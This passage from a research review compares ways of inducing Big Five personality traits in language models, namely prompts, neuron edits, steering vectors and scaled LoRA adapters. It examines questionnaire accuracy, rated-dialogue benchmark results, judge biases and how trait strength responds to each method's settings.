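| Conscientiousness | 0.915 | 0.284 |
| Extraversion | 0.455 | 0.247 |
| Agreeableness | 0.185 | 0.271 |
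| Neuroticism | 0.462 | 0.289 |
| Average | 0.511 | 0.275 |

The vectors were more accurate than the prompts on every trait except agreeableness. More than half of their advantage comes from conscientiousness, on which the prompts did very badly, but the vectors would still lead by 0.27 to 0.41 without it.

If people's trait scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7, an average error of 0.5 is only slightly better than the error of about 0.56 from giving everyone the average score. Huang and colleagues don't report this comparison, but it suggests that the prompts captured little about the individuals and the vectors captured a fair amount.

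However, the researchers calibrated the vectors with 200 practice runs on the test questionnaire and apparently did no such runs for the prompts. A developer could calibrate the graded adjectives on Mistral in the same way. The study therefore shows that calibrated vectors beat uncalibrated prompts, and some of the gain may be due to the calibration.

The fitted weights also show that the openness vector hardly affected the openness score, which responded most to the extraversion vector. The method could still reach its openness targets by using whichever vectors moved the score. This is fine for matching questionnaire scores, but a model that reaches its openness target by becoming more extraverted may not talk much like an imaginative person.

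The error of 0.275 isn't comparable with NPTI's average of 0.70 per trait in the other test, because the two were calculated differently. Huang and colleagues compare trait scores, in which errors on separate items can cancel out, while Zhu and colleagues count every item's error in full.

### Option order and wording

A questionnaire score is only meaningful if the model's answers depend on what the statements mean. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023), an early paper on this problem, suggests checking this by reversing the order of the answer options, so that they run from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate" instead of the other way round. A respondent who understands the question will choose a different letter but give the same answer. The paper calls this option-order symmetry and argues that a test without it can't be reliable. It concludes that the answers of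 models at the time disregarded the situation in the question.

The two matching studies list the answer options in opposite orders. Zhu and colleagues put "very accurate" first, as option A, while Huang and colleagues ask for a number and list 1, "very inaccurate", first. A model that tends to choose the first option would seem to agree with everything in one study and disagree with everything in the other. Huang and colleagues don't report a run with the scale reversed, so it's unclear how much their fitted model depends on the format. Ma, Zhang and Weng found that the wording of the prompt also matters, so a linear model fitted under one wording may be inaccurate under another.

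### Agreeing with everything

A respondent can also agree too readily, regardless of the order of the options. Psychologists guard against this by including statements that describe both ends of a trait. An extraversion scale might contain "make friends easily" (forward-keyed) and "avoid contacts with others" (reverse-keyed). An extraverted person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. Someone who agrees with both is showing a response bias.

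It is easy to see what the bias does to a score. Let t be how far the respondent's trait is above the midpoint of 3, and let b be the tendency to agree. Ignoring the ends of the scale, the average raw answers are

forward-keyed: 3 + t + b

reverse-keyed: 3 − t + b

The researcher flips the reverse-keyed answers by subtracting them from 6, which gives 3 + t − b. If a fraction f of the items is forward-keyed, the trait score is

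score = 3 + t + (2f − 1)b

With equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, f is 0.5 and the bias cancels out. A respondent with no leaning either way (t = 0) and a bias of 1 scores 4 if all the items are forward-keyed and 2 if they are all reverse-keyed.

These equations also suggest a way to tell whether respondents differ mainly in the trait, t, or in response bias, b. If they differ mainly in t, those with higher forward-keyed averages will have lower reverse-keyed ones. If they differ mainly in b, the two averages will rise and fall together. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) applied this test to the 300-item IPIP-NEO, with 20,993 people for comparison. It found that differences between people came mostly from the trait, while differences between language models came mostly from response bias. It also found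 that this bias makes a model's profile unstable, so a researcher can change the profile by switching between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed questionnaires.

This is strong evidence against ranking models by their questionnaire scores, for example by calling one company's model more agreeable than another's. It is a smaller problem for experiments on induced personality, which usually compare a model with itself. If b is the same in the high-pole and low-pole runs, subtracting one score from the other cancels it.

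The agreement bias b doesn't cancel if the intervention changes it. PAS is the most obvious candidate for this, since its probes may detect agreement in general rather than the trait. Zhu and colleagues' item-by-item error would reflect some of the change. If a model with a bias of 1 imitated a neutral, unbiased person, it would be off by one point on every item, even though its trait score on a balanced questionnaire would be perfect. But some people also agree too readily, and for them a method could lower its error by copying that habit instead of their personality. Researchers could easily check for this by reporting the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages separately. If a method makes a model more extraverted, the forward-keyed average should rise and the reverse-keyed average should fall.

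### From self-description to behavior

A model's answers are only a self-description, even when they are consistent. Psychologists trust personality questionnaires for people because decades of research link people's answers to how they behave and what their friends say about them. None of that research involved language models, so a score of 4 for extraversion may mean something different for a model. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) disputes the assumption that the tests are also valid for models, and Deng and colleagues cite the same research group's concern that multiple-choice questions can produce biased or inaccurate results.

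*The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a dissociation between models' self-descriptions and their behavior. An intervention meant to induce a personality could therefore change a model's questionnaire answers without changing how it behaves. For example, a model might rate "make friends easily" as very accurate and then write stiff, reserved replies. This could happen because a method only needs to shift the probabilities of five options to change a questionnaire answer, while a conversation requires hundreds of word choices that fit the same character.

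PAS may change only how a model describes itself, since it matches questionnaire answers well but hardly changes answers to open questions in Deng and colleagues' tests. The difference could also come from the targets, which were a moderate, individual profile on the questionnaire and extremes on the open questions. To separate the two explanations, researchers could set a model to one person's profile, give it the questionnaire, and have raters who don't know the profile estimate the five traits from its answers to open questions. If the questionnaire scores matched the person but the raters' estimates didn't, the method would have changed only the self-description.

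How well a questionnaire tests a method depends on what the model will be used for. If a social scientist wants a model to answer surveys as a particular person would, the questionnaire is a sample of the task itself, provided the method hasn't already used the test items. This doesn't hold for a game character, because players won't give it questionnaires.

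## Results on rated dialogue

Players judge a game character by what it says, so a better test for that use is to ask a model open questions and have someone rate the answers. Deng and colleagues made the broadest comparison of this kind, testing six methods on the same PersonalityBench questions. Later studies tested sparser neuron edits and better-tuned trait vectors, but each left out some of the competing methods.

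### Six methods on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct

The table gives Deng and colleagues' trait scores, where 6 means no effect and 10 is perfect. The variance across answers is in brackets.

| Trait | Fine-tuning | NPTI | P² prompt | Adjective prompt | ActAdd | PAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 9.87 (0.25) | 9.64 (0.49) | 9.68 (0.42) | 9.72 (0.34) | 8.20 (2.90) | 6.48 (1.01) |
| Conscientiousness | 9.23 (0.85) | 9.25 (0.66) | 9.24 (1.18) | 9.24 (1.06) | 6.61 (2.75) | 6.69 (1.63) |
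| Extraversion | 9.86 (0.15) | 9.86 (0.14) | 9.46 (0.68) | 9.50 (1.02) | 8.84 (1.44) | 7.57 (2.81) |
| Neuroticism | 9.42 (0.75) | 9.92 (0.07) | 9.54 (0.66) | 7.18 (1.22) | 8.90 (1.78) | 6.98 (1.58) |
| Openness | 9.66 (0.44) | 8.50 (1.08) | 9.21 (1.19) | 6.31 (1.14) | 8.52 (1.83) | 6.93 (1.52) |
| Average | 9.61 (0.49) | 9.43 (0.49) | 9.43 (0.83) | 8.39 (0.96) | 8.20 (2.10) | 6.93 (1.71) |

NPTI and the P² prompt have the same average score, but NPTI leads by 0.38 on neuroticism and 0.40 on extraversion, while the prompt leads by 0.71 on openness. With about 90 questions per trait, each of these differences is more than four standard errors, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain them. The two methods are level on agreeableness and conscientiousness.

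Openness also accounts for fine-tuning's lead over NPTI. On the other four traits, NPTI averages 9.67, fine-tuning 9.60 and the P² prompt 9.48. NPTI's search selects more neurons for openness than for any other trait, so a shortage of neurons doesn't explain its weakness there. IRiS, which weights neurons by topic, later raised the openness score to 9.63, so the problem may be which neurons NPTI edits or how strongly it edits each one.

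Four very different methods scored between 9.23 and 9.25 on conscientiousness. This could be a coincidence, but it might also mean that some questions give a model little chance to seem careless or careful, or that the judge rarely gives extreme ratings for this trait. If so, the test can't show which of the four works best.

Deng and colleagues treat NPTI's low variance as further evidence that it produces a stable personality. But when a trait's average score is near the maximum, its variance is almost bound to be low. A neuroticism score of 9.92 is 0.08 short of perfect. If that shortfall is split equally between the two poles, about one answer in 25 at each pole was a point below the best rating. This alone would give a total variance of about 0.08, close to the reported 0.07. Variance is more informative when the averages are equal, as they are for conscientiousness. NPTI's variance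 on that trait is little more than half that of the P² prompt, so NPTI produced fewer answers that clearly missed the target.

ActAdd, the only method in the table that adds a vector to the residual stream, scored slightly lower on average than the adjective prompt. Its results varied widely by trait. It had little effect on conscientiousness, but it scored clearly higher than the adjective prompt on neuroticism and openness, and it matched NPTI on openness.

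### How people ranked the answers

Deng and colleagues also had five people rank the answers from five of the methods, excluding ActAdd, by how well they expressed the intended trait. The answers covered 20 questions for each pole of each trait, 200 in total. The table gives average ranks, so lower numbers are better.

| Trait | NPTI | P² prompt | Fine-tuning | Adjective prompt | PAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
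| Agreeableness | 2.40 | 2.41 | 2.45 | 2.33 | 3.21 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.51 | 2.41 | 2.49 | 2.63 | 3.31 |
| Extraversion | 2.09 | 2.39 | 2.21 | 2.58 | 3.80 |
| Neuroticism | 1.85 | 2.28 | 2.60 | 3.15 | 3.69 |
| Openness | 2.48 | 2.13 | 2.12 | 3.25 | 3.00 |
| Average | 2.27 | 2.32 | 2.37 | 2.79 | 3.40 |

The top three methods are too close to separate. If the gap between two methods varies by about one place from question to question, its standard error over 200 questions is about 0.07. NPTI's lead of 0.05 over the P² prompt could easily be chance, and its lead of 0.10 over fine-tuning is only weak evidence that it does better.

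The people evidently found many answers hard to tell apart too. Five ranks without ties always average 3, but the ranks in the bottom row average 2.63, so people must often have given several answers the same rank. Deng and colleagues found that pairs of raters agreed on the order of two answers between 65% and 87% of the time.

The human rankings support the ratings from ChatGPT, the judge model. On neuroticism, people and ChatGPT put all five methods in the same order. On openness, both put fine-tuning and the P² prompt ahead of NPTI, and both put the adjective prompt last, below even PAS. This much agreement would be surprising if ChatGPT were responding to something people don't notice.

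### Qwen, Mistral and Gemma

Deng and colleagues repeated the test on three more models, but only with NPTI and the two prompts. The table gives averages over the five traits. The last column takes the better of the two prompts for each trait before averaging.

| Model | NPTI | Adjective prompt | P² prompt | Better prompt for each trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 9.43 | 8.39 | 9.43 | 9.44 |
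| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.47 | 8.55 | 8.27 | 8.99 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 8.22 | 7.98 | 7.41 | 8.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.15 | 7.91 | 8.86 | 9.07 |

NPTI had the highest average on each of the three new models. It beat both prompts on all five traits in Qwen, but on only three in Mistral and two in Gemma. It trailed prompting most on agreeableness in Mistral, where it scored 7.43 and the adjective prompt scored 8.46.

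The averages understate how well prompting can work. For example, the P² prompt did badly on agreeableness and conscientiousness in Qwen, while the adjective prompt did well on both. A developer who tried both prompts and kept the better one for each trait would nearly match NPTI on every model except Qwen. This is a fair comparison because the researchers also adjusted NPTI's strength for each model. They chose the strength for LLaMA from trait and fluency scores, and they don't mention using a separate set of questions to choose it.

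### DPN-LE and a second run of the prompts

Zheng and colleagues tested DPN-LE on the same benchmark and reran the two prompts on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. They copied the scores for NPTI and PAS from Deng and colleagues. The table shows both sets of prompt scores beside those for DPN-LE.

| Trait | Adjective prompt, first run / second run | P² prompt, first run / second run | DPN-LE |
|---|---|---|---|
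| Agreeableness | 9.72 / 9.73 | 9.68 / 9.59 | 9.47 |
| Conscientiousness | 9.24 / 8.98 | 9.24 / 9.09 | 8.75 |
| Extraversion | 9.50 / 9.26 | 9.46 / 9.39 | 8.82 |
| Neuroticism | 7.18 / 8.04 | 9.54 / 9.53 | 9.93 |
| Openness | 6.31 / 7.42 | 9.21 / 9.16 | 8.58 |
| Average | 8.39 / 8.69 | 9.43 / 9.35 | 9.11 |

The adjective prompt's score rose by 0.30 on average, and by more than a point on openness, even though the model and benchmark were the same. Small differences in setup, such as the wording around the adjective or the version of the judge, might explain the gain. The P² prompt's score changed by only 0.08, perhaps because a full description leaves less room for interpretation than a single adjective like "open" or "closed".

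DPN-LE scored 0.32 lower than NPTI, which is about as much as the adjective prompt's score changed between the two runs. Without a new run of NPTI, it's hard to know how much of that gap is real. The comparison with the P² prompt is more reliable, because Zheng and colleagues ran both methods. The P² prompt scored higher on every trait except neuroticism, and its average was 0.24 higher.

DPN-LE's average of 9.11 also depends on choosing a separate strength for each trait and pole. Zheng and colleagues report the strengths that gave the highest trait scores, and don't describe using a separate set of questions to choose them. With the strength fixed at 1 throughout, the average drops to 8.59, slightly below the second run of the adjective prompt.

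On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct they did fix the strength at 1, and DPN-LE averaged 8.89, compared with 8.44 for the adjective prompt and 8.19 for the P² prompt. They call this the best overall average, but their table omits NPTI, which averaged 9.47 on the same model in Deng and colleagues' earlier results. NPTI also scored higher than DPN-LE on all five traits. The two teams' prompt averages on Qwen differ by only about 0.1, so a difference between runs is unlikely to explain NPTI's lead of 0.58. Tuning DPN-LE for Qwen might reduce that lead.

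### Trait gains on Gemma-2-2B

Handa and colleagues compared mean-difference vectors, rather than neuron edits, with fine-tuning and few-shot prompting. They report vector results only for Gemma-2-2B, not for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. Each gain in the table is the classifier's trait score with the method minus the score without it.

| Trait | LoRA fine-tuning | Few-shot prompt | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
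| Extraversion | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Agreeableness | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Neuroticism | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Openness | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.39 |

Fine-tuning had the highest average only because of agreeableness. Few-shot prompting did slightly better on the other four traits. Trait vectors came last on every trait, with an average gain just over half that of fine-tuning.

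All three methods raised openness only slightly, which Handa and colleagues attribute to the models already being open. A model that scores 0.75 before any intervention can gain at most 0.25. They tried to improve the openness vector by keeping only the clearest examples and adding a direction that separates openness from conscientiousness, but the final gain was only 0.10. The experiment tested only the high pole of each trait, and testing the low pole would have left more room for openness to change.

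The vectors were also at a disadvantage for reasons that have little to do with whether trait vectors work in general. Handa and colleagues tried only four layers (5, 10, 15 and 20) and recorded the activations just after the normalization that follows attention. In Gemma 2, the activations at that point are only one layer's attention output, before the layer adds it to the residual stream. A vector taken there could miss whatever the feed-forward blocks and earlier layers contribute to the trait.

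The classifier may also favor fine-tuning. It comes from the same earlier study as the dataset, and the researchers trained the adapters on that dataset's high-trait replies. A fine-tuned model learns to imitate the style of these replies, including habits unrelated to personality, and the classifier could give it higher scores for that. The researchers note, for example, that fine-tuning can make a model start using emoji.

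### Tuned vectors against the P² prompt

Blas and colleagues tested trait vectors under much more favorable conditions, using 14 instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families. For each questionnaire item, GPT-5.1 wrote everyday situations that ended in an open question, such as what the respondent would do after seeing children throw rocks at a tied-up dog. The models' answers all began with "I would" and could be up to 64 tokens long.

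For each trait and pole, the researchers searched for the best strength at every layer. They scored answers during this search with a small classifier because a commercial judge model would have cost too much. They kept the layer and strength with the largest effect, and GPT-5.1 rated the answers from the final comparison.

Of the six kinds of vector compared, the mean difference from whole statements, rather than from "Yes" and "No" answers, had the strongest effect on open answers in 89.5% of cases. No other kind was strongest in more than 2.1%. On the questionnaire, the whole-statement vector had a smaller lead, with 47.3% against 28.6% for the next best. The choice of vector therefore matters more in dialogue than on a questionnaire, and a weak result for one kind of vector is little evidence about the others.

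The effect was strongest when the researchers added the vector at every token of the answer and weaker when they added it at every second token. This may explain why Frising and Balcells, who added their vector at only one token, got little change in open answers.

The next table compares the best vector with the P² prompt, on the same scale as PersonalityBench. It leaves out Gemma-3-1B, where the vectors almost never worked.

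| Model | Trait vector | P² prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.0 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.3 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.1 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.2 | 8.7 |

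The vectors scored higher than prompting on 11 models. Blas and colleagues report these gains as 3.6% to 16.4% of the total score, which understates them because a method with no effect already scores 6. On Olmo-3.1-32B, for example, the prompt raised the score 1.3 points above 6 and the vector raised it 2.5 points, nearly twice as much.

All three failures were on Gemma models, and the one on the 27B model was large. Handa and colleagues also report vector results only for a Gemma model, so the model family may partly explain why those results were poor. It's unclear why Gemma would be harder to steer. Blas and colleagues don't explain the failure on the 1B model.

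Combining the vector with the P² prompt beat either one alone on 13 models, with gains of 5.6% to 21.9% over the prompt and 3.3% to 26.7% over the vector. The largest gain over the vector must be on Gemma-3-27B, where the percentages imply a combined score of 9.5. The vector was much weaker than the prompt on that model, but adding it to the prompt still improved the result.

The comparison favors the vectors in two ways. First, Blas and colleagues searched every layer and many strengths for each vector, apparently using the same questions as in the final test, but did no similar search for a better P² description. With so many settings, some will do well on those questions by luck. Using a different judge for the final ratings reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Second, the vectors came from short first-person statements beginning with "I", which closely resemble the short "I would"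 answers in the test. The advantage may not hold for 300-word answers like those in PersonalityBench.

The earlier *Psychological Steering in LLMs* reached the opposite conclusion, finding prompting the most consistently effective approach and vectors better for adjusting a trait's intensity. Blas and colleagues largely followed that study's method, and two of them had worked on it. They attribute the earlier result to testing too few strengths, in units that aren't comparable across layers. This is plausible, since a vector at a tenth of its best strength would look useless. But they also added their vectors only to the answer and used recordings of whole statements, so better tuning may not fully explain the different result.

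Feng and colleagues had also reported that vectors beat the P² prompt, but Blas and colleagues say that nobody could yet replicate that study. The results from Blas and colleagues are therefore the best evidence that a well-tuned vector can outperform this prompt in short answers.

### What the judges reward

Deng and colleagues ask ChatGPT to give a higher rating for "a stronger reflection of the specified trait". Their prompt has no criterion for whether a real person would talk that way. An introvert who politely leaves a party early might get a 2 for extraversion, while one who hides in the bathroom and complains about everyone there might get a 1. When the target is low extraversion, the lower rating counts as the better result, so the benchmark favors exaggerated responses over realistic ones.

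Their sample answers suggest how this could happen. They print six pairs of answers to show that NPTI combines traits better than the adjective prompt. Five of the six adjective-prompt answers begin with "Ugh", including one from a model meant to be introverted and agreeable and one from a model meant to be open and unconscientious. Two of the NPTI answers do too. "Ugh" is an easy way to signal a strong personality in a single reply, but it would become tiresome in a character that a player talks to every day.

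The human rankings show that ChatGPT and people recognize roughly the same signals of a trait. They don't show whether the answers are believable, because the raters, like ChatGPT, judged how well the answers expressed the trait. To test believability, researchers could mix the models' answers with answers from people who had taken a personality test, and ask raters to pick out the human ones.

The judge may also favor methods that use the same personality descriptions as the benchmark. Its instructions list factors to consider for each trait, and ChatGPT wrote the PersonalityBench descriptions from such a list. NPTI finds its neurons while the model follows these descriptions, and the P² prompt puts one directly before the question. ActAdd uses opposing prompts, PAS uses questionnaire statements, and the adjective prompt uses a single word. These last three are the methods that average below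 9 on LLaMA. Better source material could explain part of the difference, regardless of whether a method edits neurons, attention heads or the residual stream.

Scores near the ceiling also hide differences. ChatGPT can't rate an answer above 5, so it gives the same rating to a clearly extraverted answer and an absurdly extraverted one. A method that exaggerates a trait doesn't get a lower trait score unless the text stops making sense. Once several methods average 9.4 or more, a difference of a tenth of a point mostly depends on a few answers rated 4 instead of 5, or 2 instead of 1.

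Finally, all these tests use single answers, a limitation that Handa and colleagues acknowledge. This probably favors prompting, because a prompt's influence can fade over a conversation. The effects of neuron edits and vectors shouldn't fade in the same way, but their results could still get worse as a conversation continues, because the model's exaggerated replies become part of its input and may lead it to exaggerate further.

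### No direct test of neuron edits against tuned vectors

None of these studies compares a neuron edit with a tuned mean-difference vector. Deng and colleagues tested NPTI against ActAdd, a weak representative of vector methods, and don't report which layer they used or how they chose the strength. Zheng and colleagues compared DPN-LE with prompts, PAS and NPTI, but not with any vector in the residual stream. Blas and colleagues cite NPTI without running it, and *The Steerable Self* compares only ways of finding and using directions.

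Two of the studies include the P² prompt and use the same scoring formula, which allows a rough indirect comparison of their methods. The table shows how far each method scored above the prompt on the most similar models.

| Model family | NPTI minus P² prompt | Tuned vector minus P² prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.0 (LLaMA-3-8B) | 0.4 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Qwen | 1.2 (Qwen2.5-7B) | 0.8 (Qwen3-8B) |
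| Gemma | 0.3 (Gemma-2-9B) | 0.4 (Gemma-3-12B) |

Neither method has a consistent lead. The Gemma row also presents vectors favorably, since they lost to the prompt by 0.8 on Gemma-3-4B and by 1.5 on Gemma-3-27B. The two studies used different questions, answer lengths and judges, and probably different P² descriptions, any of which could explain differences of this size. Blas and colleagues also argue that NPTI may not be fully tuned, because Deng and colleagues tried only a narrow range of strengths.

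A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could record one model's neuron activations and residual stream while it answers one set of questions under one set of descriptions. They could then build NPTI, DPN-LE and a mean-difference vector from these recordings, tune all three to the same fluency on a second set of questions, and compare them on a third. With the source material and tuning held equal, any remaining difference would come from how each method changes the model.

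## Controlling how strong each trait is, alone and in combination

Most scores for rated dialogue come from methods running at or near their best strength. They don't show whether a developer could use the same method to make a character slightly anxious or fairly outgoing. For that, the trait has to rise steadily as the developer raises the strength coefficient and fall steadily as they lower it. The text also has to stay readable over a useful range of settings, and it helps if a given setting has about the same effect on every trait. To set a whole personality profile, the developer also needs to be able to change one trait without moving the other four.

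### How DPN-LE responds to its strength setting

Zheng and colleagues ran DPN-LE on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct at five values of γ, editing the same neurons each time. Each cell below gives the trait score (6 means no effect and 10 is perfect), followed by fluency (from 2 to 10).

| Trait | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 1.0 | γ = 1.2 | γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 6.84 / 9.96 | 7.76 / 9.89 | 8.28 / 9.76 | 8.77 / 9.56 | 9.51 / 8.74 |
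| Conscientiousness | 6.97 / 10.00 | 7.43 / 9.94 | 8.15 / 9.73 | 8.61 / 9.00 | 9.19 / 6.84 |
| Extraversion | 7.33 / 9.99 | 7.99 / 9.89 | 8.39 / 9.20 | 8.07 / 7.61 | 6.20 / 2.67 |
| Neuroticism | 8.62 / 9.98 | 9.32 / 9.94 | 9.62 / 9.75 | 9.85 / 9.10 | 9.71 / 5.35 |
| Openness | 6.86 / 9.98 | 7.62 / 9.59 | 8.49 / 8.22 | 8.97 / 5.56 | 7.82 / 3.52 |
| Average | 7.32 / 9.98 | 8.02 / 9.85 | 8.59 / 9.33 | 8.85 / 8.17 | 8.49 / 5.42 |

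On average, the trait score rises at a nearly constant rate of about 2.6 points per unit of γ up to γ = 1. Above that it rises half as fast, and by 1.5 it has started to fall.

The individual traits respond less regularly to γ. Neuroticism climbs steeply and then levels off, while openness starts slowly and rises fastest between 0.8 and 1.0. A γ of 0.5 takes neuroticism 66% of the way from no effect to a perfect score, but agreeableness only 21%. A developer who set all five traits to 0.5 would therefore get a very anxious or very calm character whose other traits had changed only a little. Zheng and colleagues found that the best γ on the IPIP-NEO questionnaire also differs by trait.

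Extraversion is the first trait whose score starts to fall as γ increases, from 8.39 at γ = 1 to 8.07 at 1.2 and 6.20 at 1.5. At γ = 1.5, the fluency score for extraversion is 2.67, close to the minimum. Both the extraverted and the introverted model write near-gibberish, so the judge rates them similarly and the trait score returns to about 6.

Openness loses fluency even sooner. Its fluency score falls to 8.22 at γ = 1 and 5.56 at 1.2, while the trait score keeps rising to 8.97. Tuning γ by the trait score alone would select a setting at which fluency has already dropped. To avoid this, the next table uses the highest γ that Zheng and colleagues tested with a fluency of at least 9.

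| Trait | Highest γ with fluency of 9 or more | Trait score there |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 1.2 | 8.77 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.2 | 8.61 |
| Extraversion | 1.0 | 8.39 |
| Neuroticism | 1.2 | 9.85 |
| Openness | 0.8 | 7.62 |

By this standard, DPN-LE can use nearly the whole scale for neuroticism but only 40% of it for openness. The cutoff of 9 is arbitrary, and a finer sweep might find usable settings between those in the table.

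The two directions aren't symmetrical either. The low-pole edit is the exact reverse of the high-pole edit, but on all five traits the high pole scored best at a lower γ. For extraversion, the best settings were 0.8 toward extraverted and 1.2 toward introverted. The unedited model's starting point doesn't explain the whole pattern. A model that is already agreeable needs only a small push to reach the top of the scale, but LLaMA starts out calm, so it should need a larger push to become neurotic than to become calmer, and the best settings were 0.8 for neurotic and 1.3 for calm. The high-pole edits may damage the text sooner, but the strength table adds the two poles together, so it can't be used to check this.

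Setting γ separately for each trait and pole is worth the effort. Zheng and colleagues got an average trait score of 9.11 and a fluency score of 9.08 with separate values, compared with 8.85 and 8.17 with a shared γ of 1.2.

They also report that the weighted variant stays more fluent at high settings, scoring 6.58 at γ = 1.5 compared with 5.42 for the plain edit. But if the weights are evenly spread, the variant at 1.5 is only about as strong as a plain edit at 1.31, which would score 7.1 by interpolation. So the variant probably seems more robust only because a given γ produces a weaker edit.

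### NPTI's lowest setting still changes the model

For NPTI, Deng and colleagues found that raising γ strengthens agreeableness and lowers fluency, for both poles of the trait. They describe the trends for the other four traits as consistent with this. They chose the γ with the highest trait score among settings whose fluency, rounded to one decimal place, was no lower than that of the prompts. This gave a γ of 1.4 for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct.

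Blas and colleagues say that γ was tried from 0.4 to 1.5 in NPTI, and criticize that range as too narrow. The criticism is stronger for trait vectors than for NPTI, where γ has a meaningful scale because it is multiplied by each neuron's own 95th-percentile value. The range therefore covers additions of up to 1.5 times that value, before the weighting function reduces them. The selection rule would also have picked 1.5 over 1.4 if 1.5 had given a higher trait score with acceptable fluency. A wider sweep might still help on other models, for which Deng and colleagues adjusted γ separately.

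Their rule is meant to find the strongest acceptable edit, but NPTI also has a problem with weak edits. The clamps don't weaken as γ falls, so an edit toward disagreeableness clamps about 21,000 agreeable neurons whether γ is 1.4 or 0.01. A developer who changes the setting from slightly agreeable to slightly disagreeable therefore switches from one set of clamps to another, and the model's behavior may change abruptly.

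A developer can easily measure the size of the jump by running both edits with γ at zero. If the jump is large, the developer could make the clamp gradual by replacing each positive value n with (1 − c)n and raising c from 0 to 1 along with γ. At c = 0.25, a neuron at 0.4 would go to 0.3 instead of zero.

### Calibrated units for trait vectors

Blas and colleagues point out that when a trait vector has length 1, the best α can be 10,000 or more, which a search in small steps would never reach. They measured α in "centroid units", each equal to half the distance between the high-pole and low-pole averages, which let them raise α in whole steps on every model and layer.

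The sweep over α had no upper limit and stopped when the text deteriorated. A small classifier rated the fluency of each answer, and the sweep ended if the average rating fell below 95% of the unedited model's average or if more than 5% of answers fell below 90% of that average. It also ended if the model repeated its answers word for word for three steps in a row.

A centroid unit measures distance inside the model, not change in personality. For openness in Gemma-3-12B, the best setting was 8 units, four times the distance between the average open and average closed statements, so a setting of 1 doesn't mean "about as open as the example statements". Equal settings may also have different effects across traits, such as 4 units of openness and 4 units of extraversion. Centroid units make the search practical, but the developer still has to measure what each setting does.

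Choosing the setting for a target rating is simple if the rating rises in a straight line with the setting. For example, if the unedited model is rated 3.0 for extraversion and a setting of 8 units raises this to 4.8, each unit adds 0.225, so a setting of 4 gives a target rating of 3.9.

Blas and colleagues tested whether trait ratings change linearly with vector strength. For both poles of five traits in 13 models, they applied the vectors at ten evenly spaced strengths between zero and the best setting, then fitted a line to each of the 130 sets of ratings. R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the line accounts for, was at least 0.95 in 48% of cases, at least 0.85 in 89% and at least 0.75 in 96%. They conclude that the vectors give near-linear control.

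Meeting the lower two thresholds is weak evidence for this. A trait with no gradation, which stays at its lowest rating for the first five strengths and jumps to its highest for the last five, would still give a straight-line fit an R² of 0.76. If the middle two of those ten strengths were rated at the midpoint, R² would be 0.87. Only the 0.95 threshold excludes a switch like this, so the result is convincing for about half of the cases. The ratings also seem to come from the classifier that guided the sweeps, which was trained on the same statements as the vectors, so ratings from a separate judge might follow a different curve.

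Blas and colleagues checked whether a vector for one trait also moves the other four. They averaged the correlations between the target trait and each of the others as α rises, and got 0.4 for Qwen3-8B and 0.7 for Gemma-3-12B. They describe this average as the amount the other traits move, but a correlation measures only how consistently two things move together. If agreeableness rose by 0.01 every time extraversion rose by 0.5, the correlation would be 1. They also kept only traits whose ratings were roughly linear in α, and any two such traits must have a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Developers therefore can't use this average to judge how large the side effects are.

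The direction of the side effects only partly matched human personality, in which conscientiousness, agreeableness and calmness tend to go together, as do extraversion and openness. The vectors reproduced the link between agreeableness and conscientiousness in 10 of the 13 models, but the link between conscientiousness and calmness in only one. A developer who induces one trait therefore can't count on getting the others that usually accompany it in people.

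A developer can also swap vectors in the middle of an answer, which a fixed prompt doesn't allow. Blas and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write an essay on *Finding Nemo* while they switched between three vectors. Under the sadism vector, Nemo's father became a villain who enjoyed his captives' fear. The transitions were smooth, though the researchers had to adjust the vectors' strengths by hand to keep the text fluent.

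### Scaling an adapter

Graded prompts offer a few fixed steps, such as "a bit" and "extremely". A LoRA adapter, by contrast, can be as gradual as a vector. Instead of adding the trained update BA to a weight matrix W in full, the developer multiplies it by a number c:

W′ = W + cBA

At c = 0 this is the original model and at c = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. A value of 0.5 halves the change to every matrix, and a negative value reverses the change, so one adapter for extraversion might serve for introversion too. For two traits, the developer adds two scaled updates:

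W′ = W + c₁B₁A₁ + c₂B₂A₂

The adapter adds cBAx to the layer's output, where c is the adapter's scale, B and A are its learned matrices, and x is the token's vector. This change depends on x, while a trait vector adds the same change at every token. Doubling c doubles the change for a given x but may not double the effect on personality, because later layers don't necessarily respond in proportion to their inputs. An adapter's scale therefore needs calibrating, as a trait vector's does.

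*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* describes the general form of this technique, task arithmetic, which adds a multiple of the difference between fine-tuned and original weights. According to the paper, merging often makes a model worse when the tasks conflict. Two personality adapters could easily conflict. For example, training for extraversion might also make the model calmer when the developer wants an anxious extravert.

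### Combining neuron edits

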